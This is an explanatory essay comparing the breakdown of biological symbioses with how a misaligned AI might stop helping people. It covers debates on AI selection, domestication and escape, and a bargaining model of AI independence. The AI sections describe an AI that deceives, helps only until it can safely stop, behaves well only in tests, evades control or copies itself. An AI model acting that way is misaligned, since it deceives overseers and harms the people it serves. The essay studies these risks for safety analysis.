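### A signal that tracks uninfected hosts

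Erez, Steinberger-Levy and colleagues (2017) discovered this signal while testing whether infected bacteria warn other bacteria, as they report in *Communication between viruses guides lysis-lysogeny decisions*. They infected the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* with the phage phi3T and filtered the bacteria and phages out of the liquid. They then grew fresh bacteria in the liquid and infected them with the same phage. More of these bacteria survived than bacteria grown in liquid from an uninfected culture.

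The cause was a chain of six amino acids encoded by the phage's genome rather than the bacterium's. Erez and colleagues named it arbitrium, Latin for "decision". When they added a synthetic version, phi3T had gone dormant in 48% of the bacteria an hour after infection, compared with 18% without it.

Inside a newly infected cell, a phage protein turns on a gene that prevents dormancy. Arbitrium binds to this protein and stops it from working, so dormancy becomes more likely. Because each round of infection releases more arbitrium, a high concentration usually means that phages have already infected many nearby bacteria and few uninfected ones remain.

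Dormant phages also respond to arbitrium. Bruce and colleagues found that these phages produce it too, and that substances released by dense populations of bacteria break it down. In growth medium without bacteria, it lasted at least 72 hours. A low concentration among many bacteria therefore suggests that most of them are uninfected, and dormant phages reactivate and kill their hosts under these conditions. As little as 5 nanomoles per litre was enough to suppress reactivation, whereas newly arrived phages clearly shifted towards dormancy only at 250 or more. This gap keeps a phage from killing its host at every small dip in the signal.

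Aframian, Omer Bendori and colleagues (2022), in *Dormant phages communicate via arbitrium to control exit from lysogeny*, report that the arbitrium signal reduces reactivation even after damage to the host's DNA. Phages surrounded by other carriers are therefore more likely to stay dormant, as expected from the last row of the table.

The experiments show that phages respond to arbitrium. Models support the idea that this response evolved because arbitrium indicates how many hosts are left, but it remains an inference. In the model of Bruce and colleagues, selection favours such a response only where the supply of hosts fluctuates. *Repeated outbreaks drive the evolution of bacteriophage communication* predicts that phages should switch to dormancy once they have killed about half of the susceptible bacteria, but nobody had tested this when the paper was published.

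A phage responds to the arbitrium signal rather than to the hosts themselves. Synthetic arbitrium made phages spare bacteria even though it didn't change the number of uninfected ones. Signals from other phages might have the same effect. Erez and colleagues found that phi3T and a related phage did not respond to each other's signals, but AZoLifeSciences' *Phages Communicate Across Species to Control Infection Decisions* (2026) describes newer research in which signals did work between phages of related *Bacillus* species.

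### Bacteria that attack once they are numerous

*Quorum sensing across bacterial and viral domains* compares arbitrium with quorum sensing, in which bacteria release small molecules and change their behaviour as the molecules build up. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium common in soil and water, is harmless to most healthy people but can infect burns and damaged lungs. When the concentration of its signal molecules passes a threshold, it turns on genes for enzymes and toxins that break down the host's tissue.

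Holding back makes sense for a small population. The enzymes take energy to make, and those from a lone bacterium would mostly drift away before they released much food. An early attack might also provoke an immune response that could wipe out a thousand bacteria but not a billion.

*P. aeruginosa* with disabled quorum-sensing genes usually does less damage in infected animals, so the link between the signal and the harm is well supported. Whether the bacteria evolved the signal to count themselves is less certain. Redfield argued in *Is quorum sensing a side effect of diffusion sensing?* (2002) that the signal may instead let a cell detect whether the substances it releases stay nearby. A few bacteria in a closed space could then respond as if they were many.

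*P. aeruginosa* also did not help its host before attacking it, so its switch runs from little effect to harm. In other bacteria, the same kind of mechanism turns on help. *Vibrio fischeri* produces light for its squid only when it is crowded inside the light organ, and the cholera bacterium turns down some of its virulence genes when it becomes dense. According to *Timescales modulate optimal lysis–lysogeny decision switches and near-term phage reproduction*, phage VP882 detects a quorum-sensing molecule made by its host, the cholera bacterium, and becomes more likely to kill as hosts become more common. Large numbers therefore favour harm only when they increase what the attacker gains from it.

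### Cleaner fish and the clients they cheat

The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites off larger reef fish, which biologists call its clients. It prefers the mucus that protects a client's skin, and biologists count eating that mucus as cheating. A client with only one cleaner within reach often chases it when it cheats. A client that ranges more widely can swim off to another cleaner.

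Bshary and Grutter tested whether these reactions make cleaners behave better in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism* (2005). They offered captive cleaners plates with prawn and fish flakes. The cleaners strongly preferred prawn, so eating it stood for eating mucus. Whenever a cleaner took prawn, the researchers used a lever to make the plate chase it or move away. After six learning trials, the cleaners ate significantly more flakes.

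A cleaner fish that cheats in front of onlookers can also lose clients it has not yet served. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006), Bshary and Grutter found that clients spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperating than near one whose behavior they had not seen. In a second experiment, plates of food stood in for clients, and cleaners learned to eat less of the preferred food when their access to an onlooker plate depended on how they treated the current one.

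These fish learned when cheating would bring a penalty. Selection probably gave them an ability to learn from consequences rather than a fixed set of responses like a phage's. The plates made the penalty immediate and certain, which a real client may fail to do, so the experiments do not show how much cheating these penalties prevent on a reef. A cleaner that cheats is not necessarily a parasite, because a client that loses some mucus may still benefit overall.

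### Corals in warm water

In *Climate change promotes parasitism in a coral symbiosis* (2018), Baker, Freeman and colleagues kept pieces of a Caribbean coral at 26°C and at 31°C, just below the temperature at which it begins to lose its algae. They tracked what each partner took up using labelled carbon and nitrogen. At 31°C, the algae took up 14% more carbon and 32% more nitrogen and divided more, but the coral did not receive proportionally more. The coral's own carbon content fell by 15%, partly because the warmth made it use energy faster.

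Baker and colleagues found that the algae kept a larger share while their host was doing worse. They call this parasitism but, like Sachs and Wilcox with their jellyfish, did not compare the hosts with ones that had no algae, even though a coral without algae often starves.

The coral case is also the weakest evidence of a switch among these cases. The algae might have a rule for taking more from a failing host, or they might grow faster in warm water. Both groups of corals were also in water with added nitrate. Corals are thought to limit their algae partly by keeping them short of nitrogen, so the nitrate may have weakened that control. Telling these explanations apart would require finding what the algae detect and blocking it.

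### The cues

Leaving the corals aside, the cases point to four circumstances in which a partner's conduct may worsen.

| Circumstance | Example | What the organism responds to | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host has little future | Lambda | The host's response to DNA damage | Kills the host and leaves |
| Alternatives are plentiful | Phage phi3T | A low level of arbitrium | Kills the host and infects others |
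| There are enough allies | *P. aeruginosa* | A build-up of its own signal | Breaks down the host's tissue |
| Punishment is weak | Cleaner wrasse | Partners that neither chase it nor leave | Takes more of the food it prefers |

Only the first cue depends on the host being in trouble. A thriving host can set off the second if it is one of many, and the third and fourth if it is slow to defend itself. The cues also interact, as when arbitrium keeps a phage in a damaged cell, so no single cue reliably predicts a switch.

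### Why a good record may say little

Suppose half the dormant phages in a collection of bacteria can reactivate and half have lost the ability. A researcher picks a bacterium carrying one of these phages and watches its descendants for a thousand generations without damaging their DNA. If no phage reactivates, the chance that the phage can still kill its host remains close to one half, because both kinds would have stayed dormant. The researcher would learn far more by giving the bacteria a single dose of a DNA-damaging drug.

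The record is sometimes useful, because switches can go off by accident and a long enough record may include such a case. *Carriage of λ Latent Virus Is Costly for Its Bacterial Host* reports that lambda burst 1–2% of its carriers per generation in the guts of mice, almost a hundred times the rate in standard laboratory conditions. Someone who had watched lambda only in the laboratory would have thought it nearly harmless. In the gut, carrying lambda benefited the bacteria only when the released phages had susceptible competitors to kill. The better a switch is at avoiding false alarms, as with phage 434 and its Hex protein, the less we can learn from a peaceful record.

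A record of helpful behaviour is better evidence if the cue has already occurred and the behaviour did not change. Researchers can also supply the cue, as Erez and colleagues did with synthetic arbitrium. This works on a phage because the synthetic molecule is identical to the natural one, but a planning AI might notice that its circumstances had been staged.

### Symbionts without a switch

Many symbionts have no such rule. *From hijackers to architects* (Rubí-Rangel, León-Félix and Villicaña, 2026) reviews cryptic prophages, which are phages that have lost genes they need to leave the chromosome. They can no longer reactivate by themselves, and their remaining genes tend to decay, except for some that benefit the bacterium. The bacteria that make amino acids for aphids have likewise lost most of the genes that other bacteria use to adjust their behaviour.

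Selection can maintain a switch from help to harm only if symbionts meet the cue often enough to benefit from responding to it. A bacterium that has passed from mother to daughter inside the same kind of insect for millions of years has had no other hosts to move to, so selection would not have maintained a switch triggered by a chance to leave. The bacterium could still become harmful if a mutant spread or if the insect stopped needing what it makes.

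## The argument from symbionts to AI, premise by premise

An AI that could plan would not need an inherited switch to stop helping people. It could work out that it no longer needed them even if no earlier AI had ever been in that position. How much we can learn about AI from symbionts depends on differences like this one. The argument from symbionts to AI has four premises:

1. A misaligned AI benefits people only while this serves its goals.
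2. Symbionts keep helping their hosts only while their own success depends on the host's, or while the host enforces their help.
3. As AI becomes more capable, its success depends less on people's, and people become less able to enforce its help.
4. AI resembles symbionts in the respects that make premise 2 true.

If all four premises are true, a misaligned AI will stop benefiting people once these ties have loosened enough. The benefit could end before any visible conflict. Mohseni points out that people and an AI could reach a peaceful agreement that both accept but that leaves people worse off than if the two had never met. Mohseni also derives a similar conclusion from a bargaining model, so the conclusion could hold even if the comparison with symbionts failed.

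### Goals, ties and capability

Premise 1 depends on what counts as serving an AI's goals. A misaligned AI might still care about people to some extent, in which case helping them would serve its goals even if it needed nothing from them. The premise leads to the conclusion only if the AI cares too little about people to keep helping them when it needs nothing from them.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that AI systems have goals like those of evolved creatures. Evolved creatures have lasting drives and an impulse to preserve themselves, whereas an AI system has narrow, context-dependent targets and does nothing until someone gives it a task. This is a reason to doubt that misaligned AI will appear, but premise 1 is only about what such an AI would do if it did. Boudry's point still affects which systems the premise covers, because a system whose goal ends with each task has little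 reason to care whether it will need people next year.

Premise 2 has exceptions. Sachs and colleagues found no breakdown in three of the seven well-studied partnerships in which the bacteria can live outside their hosts. Symbionts with weak ties to a host may keep helping because no mutant that helps less has spread, or because helping one host also makes it easier to reach others. Weak ties make breakdown possible without determining when it will happen.

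Mohseni assumes premise 3 without deriving it. AI's dependence on people would end if AI could do all human work and robots could make chips and everything else computers need. But new tasks for people might keep appearing, and then the dependence need not end. A more capable AI also need not be more independent of people. An AI that outperformed every mathematician would still stop if nobody repaired the power lines, while a much simpler program that could copy itself from computer to computer might be hard for people to stop.

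### One AI that calculates, or many variants that spread

The argument can describe either a conditional switch or an evolved shift, and different biological evidence applies to each. In a conditional switch, a single AI stops helping people because it works out that helping no longer serves its goals. In an evolved shift, less helpful AI variants spread faster or keep more resources until they outnumber the helpful ones, which can happen without any AI planning it.

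| Biological evidence | Strategic reading | Selection reading |
|---|---|---|
| Phages and cleaner fish change their behaviour when their circumstances change | Help can end abruptly, and a new opportunity can end it as well as a lost need | Little bearing, because no variant replaces another |
| Jellyfish algae and amoeba bacteria became more harmful when they had to spread between hosts | Little bearing, because the change took many generations | The way an AI spreads can affect which variants become common |
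| Soybeans penalize nodules that supply no nitrogen | A penalty works only if the AI expects it | A penalty works even if no AI expects it |
| Some root bacteria left their hosts after losing symbiosis genes | Little bearing, because the bacteria made no choice | Help can disappear without any new ability |

Hendrycks (2023) gave an early and detailed version of the selection reading in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In one of his scenarios, companies give their AI agents different rules. An agent told only to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it tends to do better. Less successful companies then copy the more successful designs. Such agents can become common even if no company wants AI that harms people.

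The two processes would look different to an inspector. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, and 10 of them belong to a less helpful variant that grows 10% faster per month than the rest. The variant would make up about 3% of the agents after one year and about half after four. A random sample of 100 agents after the first year would very probably include at least one of the less helpful ones. But if all 1,000 were copies of a single AI that was waiting for a better opportunity, the inspector might find nothing wrong until the day they all stopped helping.

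The processes can also combine. If developers delete the AI systems that misbehave in tests, the survivors may include some that behave well only in tests. Selection would then have favoured a conditional switch, much as it did in phages.

### Foresight

Natural selection can produce a switch only for circumstances that past generations faced. An AI that could reason about its circumstances would not have this limitation, so on the strategic reading, the many symbionts that lack a switch give no reason to think an AI would lack one.

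Foresight could also keep an AI helpful for longer, since it might expect people to retaliate if it stopped helping, or expect to need them again. Or it might help only until it could safely stop.

People can also look ahead, which none of the hosts in the biological cases could do. Boudry and Friederich used this point to challenge Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. But engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and they choose which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich therefore think that AI development is far from a typical case of natural selection and need not produce selfish AI.

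They also consider an AI that understands what people are selecting for and hides its motives. They say a selfish AI might well do this, but anyone who uses this possibility to explain why AI will become selfish has assumed the selfishness from the start. This is a good objection to some versions of the selection reading. It doesn't affect the strategic reading, which is about what an already misaligned AI would do.

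Another difference is that a symbiont succeeds by leaving descendants, whereas an AI's goal might have nothing to do with copying itself. *Instrumental succession* emphasizes that natural selection shaped animals' goals to serve reproduction, while engineers built AI. Boudry makes a similar point about deception. An animal's genes can become more common because it deceives others, but he argues that a language model already in use has no such stake in deceiving anyone.

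This may be too quick. If users give higher ratings to answers that mislead them, and developers train the next model on those ratings, misleading answers can affect what the next model inherits. The strategic reading requires an AI to have goals but not a stake in reproduction.

### Inheritance by design

A bacterium inherits most of its traits from its parent cell, and many new traits begin as random mutations. AI developers, by contrast, can copy a feature from a rival's system, retrain a model or design a new one from scratch. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection loses some of its power when developers share features freely, because lines of descent become tangled.

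Other researchers draw a more worrying conclusion from the same flexibility. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that AI systems could evolve much faster than organisms because they could pass on acquired traits and improve themselves by design. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the possibility that a language model could predict what it needs to survive and copy itself, then find code that provides it. Bacteria similarly pick up resistance genes from other lineages, but they cannot predict which genes they will need.

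The right conclusion depends on whether people or AI systems design new models. People can try to remove a harmful trait from every later version of a model they design, which no host can do to its symbionts. If AI systems design the models, a harmful trait could appear all at once, without a long series of slightly more harmful ancestors.

Boudry and Friederich use "horizontal transmission" to mean that lineages share features, but in virulence theory the term means that a symbiont passes to a new host. When a company borrows a rival's training method, it changes what its AI inherits but not how the AI reaches users. The experiments on jellyfish and amoebae therefore give no reason to think borrowed methods make AI more harmful. They are more relevant to AI that can spread from user to user without benefiting any of them.

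The number of generations required is also in dispute. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that a desire for dominance would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But the selection reading requires only that AI systems become less helpful, which they could do without acquiring a desire for anything. That could take far fewer generations. The bacteria in amoebae became clearly more harmful within about 560.

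### Breeders and ecosystems

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, because people control reproduction in both. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and they often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Developers have similar control over AI, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild. Even fierce competition between companies can favour docile AI if that is what customers want.

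Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), similarly distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and people's control erodes. They conclude that selfish replication in such environments reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. In Tierra, for example, small computer programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and some evolved into parasites of the others.

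Both sides agree that an ecosystem scenario would be dangerous, but they disagree about how securely people control AI now and how long that control will last.

#### Would breeding for intelligence weaken control?

Müller and colleagues object that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur colour, which have little effect on whether people can control the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape control. Boudry replies that after decades of improvement, chess programs play far better than any human but are no harder to control.

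The chess example shows that skill alone does not create a desire to escape. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI with a reason to escape could do so, because chess skill is of little use for getting out of a computer. The ability to write software and find security flaws is much more useful. This objection is therefore strongest when combined with some other reason to expect misaligned AI.

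#### Would many breeders be safer than one?

Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because users and competitors may select for traits that the original developer tried to remove. For instance, a platform might favour AI that keeps users engaged, and a criminal AI that evades filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. Medieval farmers also bred crops without a central plan, and breeders with different aims may be less likely to produce a single dangerous type.

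Boudry is right that selection by many people is not blind. But for mutualism, it also matters whether the people who choose an AI are the ones it harms. Boudry gives the example of tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. Cigarettes have harmed the people who smoke them even though they have never escaped human control.

#### Can breeders see what they are selecting?

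Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose an AI fails disastrously in one in a million tasks. A thousand tests would miss the problem 99.9% of the time, but an AI doing ten million tasks a day would fail about ten times daily.

Boudry responds that breeders chose dogs by their behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This is true, but a dog that bites harms only the people near it, and breeders can then remove it. Many copies of an AI can share a flaw and be in use worldwide before anyone discovers it.

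#### What domestication means for the argument

Some systems are hard to place in either scenario. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a language model to rewrite coding agents, tests the new versions and keeps some to rewrite further. Müller and colleagues think that such methods are moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry counts it as breeding, because people choose the tests that largely determine which agents produce new versions. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't apply the distinction without measurable thresholds.

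Domestication fits premise 2, since a breeder who removes unhelpful variants is enforcing help. If Boudry and Friederich are right about present AI, the selection reading gives little reason to expect helpful AI to disappear as long as people control how AI systems reproduce and choose the ones that benefit them. The main dispute is then about premise 3 and whether people will keep this control as AI becomes more capable.

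Boudry and Friederich suggest that if people did lose control, intelligent AI systems might plan their own evolution, so blind selection would not necessarily take over. The systems would then be the breeders, and which variants spread would depend on their goals. Evidence about evolution without foresight would be a poor guide to the result.

### What counts as the symbiont?

*Darwin in the machine* (Nugen, 2025) criticizes research that presents AI as an autonomous species subject to the same evolutionary pressures as organisms. Nugen accepts that evolution can inspire computer science, but argues that describing AI this way can mislead the public about AI and biology, and that researchers need to consider the limits of such comparisons.

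One of these limits is that it is unclear what counts as the symbiont in the AI case. For an aphid's bacteria, biologists can point to cells that grow, divide and pass to the next generation of aphids. An AI "individual" might be a running copy, a set of weights, or a product made of dozens of models that start up for a task and then shut down. The strategic reading requires something that makes plans and acts on them, which may not be the same thing that passes on its traits, as the selection reading requires. For example, ten thousand copies of one model might each pursue a different user's task while sharing a single set of weights that developers keep or replace.

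Treating AI as a species can also hide the people behind it. If a company makes its AI less helpful to earn more from advertising, the company has changed its product rather than the AI having broken off a mutualism with humanity. Mohseni allows for this by treating the people who control an AI as the other party if the AI remains a tool with no goals of its own.

These difficulties don't refute the argument, but anyone who uses it should specify which AI systems they mean and how those systems act or spread. The claim that "AI will turn on its host" is too vague to compare with any biological case.

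### Who is the host?

So far, humanity has been the host, because AI runs on chips and power that people supply. But if AI systems came to run the farms, power plants and factories, people would depend on what those systems provided, and the AI would be more like a host.

Some of the biological evidence would fit better after this reversal. The plants that gave up their root fungi, the acacias that fed their ants less once browsing mammals were gone, and *Monocercomonoides*, which lost its mitochondria, were all hosts. They are closer to an AI that keeps people alive and later finds another way to get whatever it needed from them.

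Mohseni considers the objection that some very unequal partnerships have lasted, including those between cells and mitochondria and between people and domesticated species. Mohseni thinks they last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. If an AI's partnership with people lasted for the second reason, the AI would control human reproduction as people now control that of domesticated species.

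Hendrycks expects little cooperation in such an unequal relationship. Organisms can evolve to help their relatives, or partners that return the help. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks thinks neither condition is likely to hold for AI that surpasses people in every area, because people would not be its relatives and would have little to offer in return.

But the more intelligent partner does not always control the other. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals although it has no intelligence. The host is the partner that provides what the other lives on, so a more intelligent AI could still be the symbiont if people controlled its chips and electricity.

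### Could people and AI become one individual?

The ties between people and AI might also tighten. In evolution, separate organisms have sometimes combined into a new individual whose parts reproduce together, as happened with mitochondria and the cells around them. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposed that people and AI could do the same if children received AI devices with algorithms copied from their parents' devices.

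Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes that might lead towards such a composite:

- AI systems that persist without reproducing change the conditions under which people evolve. Rainey and Hochberg had developed this idea in 2025.
- AI lineages that reproduce on their own form lasting partnerships with people.
- Parents pass AI on to their children, so that each family's people and AI form a single line of descent.

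Only the second and third routes would allow people and AI to reproduce as a unit. Natural selection could then favour combinations that did well together, as it favours helpful symbionts that pass from parent to offspring. This would be an alternative to the argument's conclusion, because the AI's success would be tied more closely to people's. Rainey does not predict that this will happen (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, 2026).

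Different speeds of change would be an obstacle. If a family's AI changed once a month and parents passed it on after 25 years, it would change 300 times before each inheritance. Variants that served the family badly could spread among its devices in the meantime, much as exploitative strains can spread within a single host.

Even a successful combination might be bad for people. Rainey notes that the parts of a new individual lose autonomy, and that the lineage that starts the transition does not always end up in control. Although people created AI, they could become like mitochondria, doing essential work under another partner's control. Rainey also imagines businesses whose AI stores their routines and can be copied to new sites, where it recruits new staff. Competition might then favour businesses that keep only the people who follow the AI's routines.

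Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more a human–AI composite would need to become a single cognitive individual. The question matters for mutualism because people and AI could reproduce as a unit and still have different goals. The unit's success would not show that people were better off than without AI.

Parts of an individual can also break away. Rainey gives the example of transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. These began as an animal's own cells, escaped its control and now spread from one animal to another. They show that a lineage can start inside its host and still come to harm it. But these cancers still need hosts, unlike an AI that no longer needed people.

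### An AI that no longer needs people

A parasite lives off its host, so an AI that needed nothing from people would not be a parasite, however much harm it did. The turn from mutualism to parasitism is therefore a good comparison only for an AI that still needs people. An AI that stopped needing them would be closer to a symbiont that abandons its host.

| What the AI does | Does it still need people? | What people lose | What limits the harm |
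|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits people | Yes | Part of what they had before AI | The AI's need for people's survival or work |
| Leaves and uses resources people don't need | No | Its help, and any skills they lost by relying on it | It takes nothing they use |
| Leaves and competes for the same resources | No | Its help, and land, energy or materials | How much the AI wants, and what it costs to take |

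People could refuse to work for an AI that exploited them, or cut off its power. These threats would do little to deter an AI with its own workers and power plants, although people might still be able to damage them.

The difference also limits how much comfort we can take from biology. Boudry points out that parasites almost never wipe out the populations they live on, and that viruses often become less lethal. But myxoma virus later became more lethal again, and parasites that spare their hosts often need them alive to spread. An AI that didn't need people would have no such reason to spare them. Boudry mentions a more relevant precedent as an exception, which is that human hunters drove several species of large animals to extinction. The hunters survived because they had other food.

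Bacterial symbionts seem to leave their hosts more often than they become parasites, but this isn't reassuring either. When *Vibrio fischeri* leaves a bobtail squid, the squid loses the bacterium's light, but the bacterium then lives in the sea and takes little that the squid needs. An AI that left might still use electricity, metals and land, which people also use. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any AI that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources people need to survive. Studies of how mutualisms end can't establish whether this is true, because it is a claim about competition.

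Once it no longer needed people, an AI that had been exploiting them might harm them less if it could get everything it wanted elsewhere, or much more if it wanted what they had. Whether an independent AI would leave people alone depends on its goals and on which resources it could use.

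## A bargaining model of when AI would stop paying for human cooperation

Mohseni uses a bargaining model to work out how much an AI would leave to people as its need for them falls. People and the AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. The model requires only that each side can affect how well the other does, and that the division depends on what each would have if cooperation stopped, so the two sides need not negotiate in words.

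| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | The share of resources people get | Set by the bargain |
| *θ* | The AI's independence, or the fraction of its productivity it would keep without people's help | From 0 to 1 |
| *x̄* | The smallest share that keeps human labour and institutions working | 0.1 |
| *x_h* | The share that leaves people as well off as before AI | 0.25 |
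| *κ* | The AI's capability, or how much it achieves of its goal with each unit of resources at full productivity | 100 |
| *α* | The AI's care for people, or the weight it gives to their payoff instead of its own goal | 0 |

People's payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are when people hold them. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their no-interaction baseline, *b_H*, is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. AI raises *s*, which lets people do equally well with less. If *s* is 4, a quarter of the resources gives them the same payoff, so *x_h* is 0.25.

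The AI's output is *κ*(1 − *x*) if people get at least *x̄*. If they get less, their labour and institutions stop working, and the AI's output is only *θκ*(1 − *x*).

### When can both sides gain?

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all and has an independence of 0.5. If it took everything and worked alone, it would produce 50. If it gave people a quarter of the resources, it would produce 75 with their help. The AI would do better by giving people any share between *x̄* and one half than by working alone.

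In general, such an AI would give up at most 1 − *θ* of the resources, because that is the fraction of its output that depends on people. The share must also be more than *x_h* to make people better off than before AI, and at least *x̄* to keep them working. A split that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x_h*)

where "max" means the larger of the two. In the example, this limit is 0.75.

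| Independence (*θ*) | AI's output without people | Most the AI would give | People's payoff at that share | Can both gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0.25 | 0.63 | No |
| 0.85 | 85 | 0.15 | 0.45 | No |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | No |

If the AI would keep 0.85 of its productivity without people, it would still trade with them, but even the best terms it would accept would leave them worse off than before AI. Mutual benefit stops being possible at 0.75, when the AI would still lose a quarter of its productivity without people.

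The condition does not depend on the AI's capability. An AI ten times as capable, with an independence of 0.5, would produce 500 alone and 750 with people who received a quarter of the resources, so it would have the same reason to cooperate. Competition between AI systems for human partners can raise people's share to 1 − *θ* but no further, because a system that gave them more would do better alone.

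### Why people might accept less than they had before

Even where both sides can gain, bargaining might not leave people better off than before AI. It guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what that side gets if talks fail. For people, this can be worse than never having dealt with AI, because they cannot return to a world without it. For example, if a company dams a river above a village and talks then fail, the village has less water than before the company came. The villagers may accept any offer that improves on this, including one that leaves them poorer than they were before the dam.

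An AI could similarly have taken land or bid up the price of energy by the time bargaining failed. If people lost half of their earlier payoff this way, their disagreement point would be 0.316, so they would do better to accept 0.4 than to refuse. The agreement would be peaceful, but they would still be worse off than before AI.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) studies the separate problem of whether people and a powerful AI would fight. In its model, peace can be stable only if the AI would be worse off confronting people. But an AI could prefer peace because people had accepted very poor terms.

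The terms depend on the AI's bargaining power, *p*, which covers advantages such as patience and speed. Mohseni uses a standard formula, the asymmetric Nash solution, which chooses the split that maximizes

(people's gain)^(1 − *p*) × (AI's gain)^*p*

Each side's gain is its payoff from a deal minus its payoff at the disagreement point. The table applies the formula to an AI with an independence of 0.3, assuming that if bargaining failed, people would lose half of their earlier payoff and the AI would lose only their help.

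| AI's bargaining power (*p*) | People's share | People's payoff | Better off than before AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.87 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.50 | No |
| Close to 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | No |

This AI would accept giving people up to 70% of the resources, but people end up below their baseline once the AI's bargaining power passes about 0.68. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working or to match their disagreement point, whichever is more.

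Mohseni also follows a hypothetical path on which the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. People fall below their baseline once independence reaches about 0.34, although a split that benefits both sides remains possible until about 0.67. Across 16,384 combinations of values, such a split existed in 62.3%, but bargaining with an uncaring AI produced one in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

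### Costs that people can impose

People may also have leverage because they can damage the AI's interests if bargaining fails. Let *γ* be the loss they could cause, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. Then the most the AI would give rises from 1 − *θ* to 1 − *θ* + *γ*, as long as that is enough to keep people working.

For instance, an AI with an independence of 0.9 would give people at most 10% of the resources to keep their help. If people could also destroy 20% of its potential output, the AI would give them up to 30%, which is more than the 25% they need. If the AI were fully independent, people would need to be able to destroy more than 25% of its potential output.

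A threat of fixed size matters less as the AI grows more capable. If people could destroy 30 units of output, they would threaten 30% of what an AI could produce at a capability of 100, but only 3% at a capability of 1,000.

A relationship that depended on such threats would not be a mutualism. Past the limit of 0.75, an AI that gave people enough to stay above their baseline would do worse than if people did not exist, which in biological terms would make people the parasites.

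### How much care would have to replace need

At full independence, and with no threat from people, an AI that doesn't care about them has no reason to leave them anything. Giving people their baseline share costs the AI *κx_h* in output, and they gain a payoff of *b_H*. An AI that weighs its own output by 1 − *α* and people's payoff by *α* would do this willingly only if *α* is large enough. Mohseni shows that mutualism requires *α* to be at least

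*κx_h* / (*κx_h* + *b_H*)

This minimum applies however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it chooses the share it likes best, so people reach their baseline only if the AI cares enough to give up even the last bit of resources they need. That bit helps people less than the first, so the AI must care more than the minimum.

| Capability (*κ*) | Minimum care under any bargain | Care needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
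|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The numbers depend on the units. If the chosen scale made people's payoffs ten times larger, the minimum for a capability of 100 would be 0.80 instead of 0.98. Mohseni therefore puts little weight on any single value and more on the minimum's rise towards 1, which happens in any fixed units if *κx_h* keeps growing relative to *b_H*.

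The rise depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people at their baseline. More resources would help with almost any open-ended goal, which partly supports the premise, but it is an assumption that their value also grows with capability.

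Mohseni repeated the calculations for goals whose value does not grow with the AI's capability. An AI that wanted only to run one factory well, for example, might need fewer resources as it grew more capable. Where the AI's independence, its bargaining power and people's potential losses were all high, the median care required was 0.51 for these goals, compared with 0.98 for goals whose value does grow with capability.

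#### Care about the wrong thing

An AI might care about a measure of people's welfare instead of the welfare itself. Suppose half of the measure tracks people's payoff and the other half never changes. An AI whose care for this measure is 0.98 would bargain as if its care for people were 0.96, which is below the minimum care needed at a capability of 100.

#### Care and correction

People may also want to be able to correct an AI, even one that gives them plenty. If no amount of consumption would make up for losing all control, an AI with all the bargaining power must have a care of at least

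*ρg* / (*ρg* + *c*)

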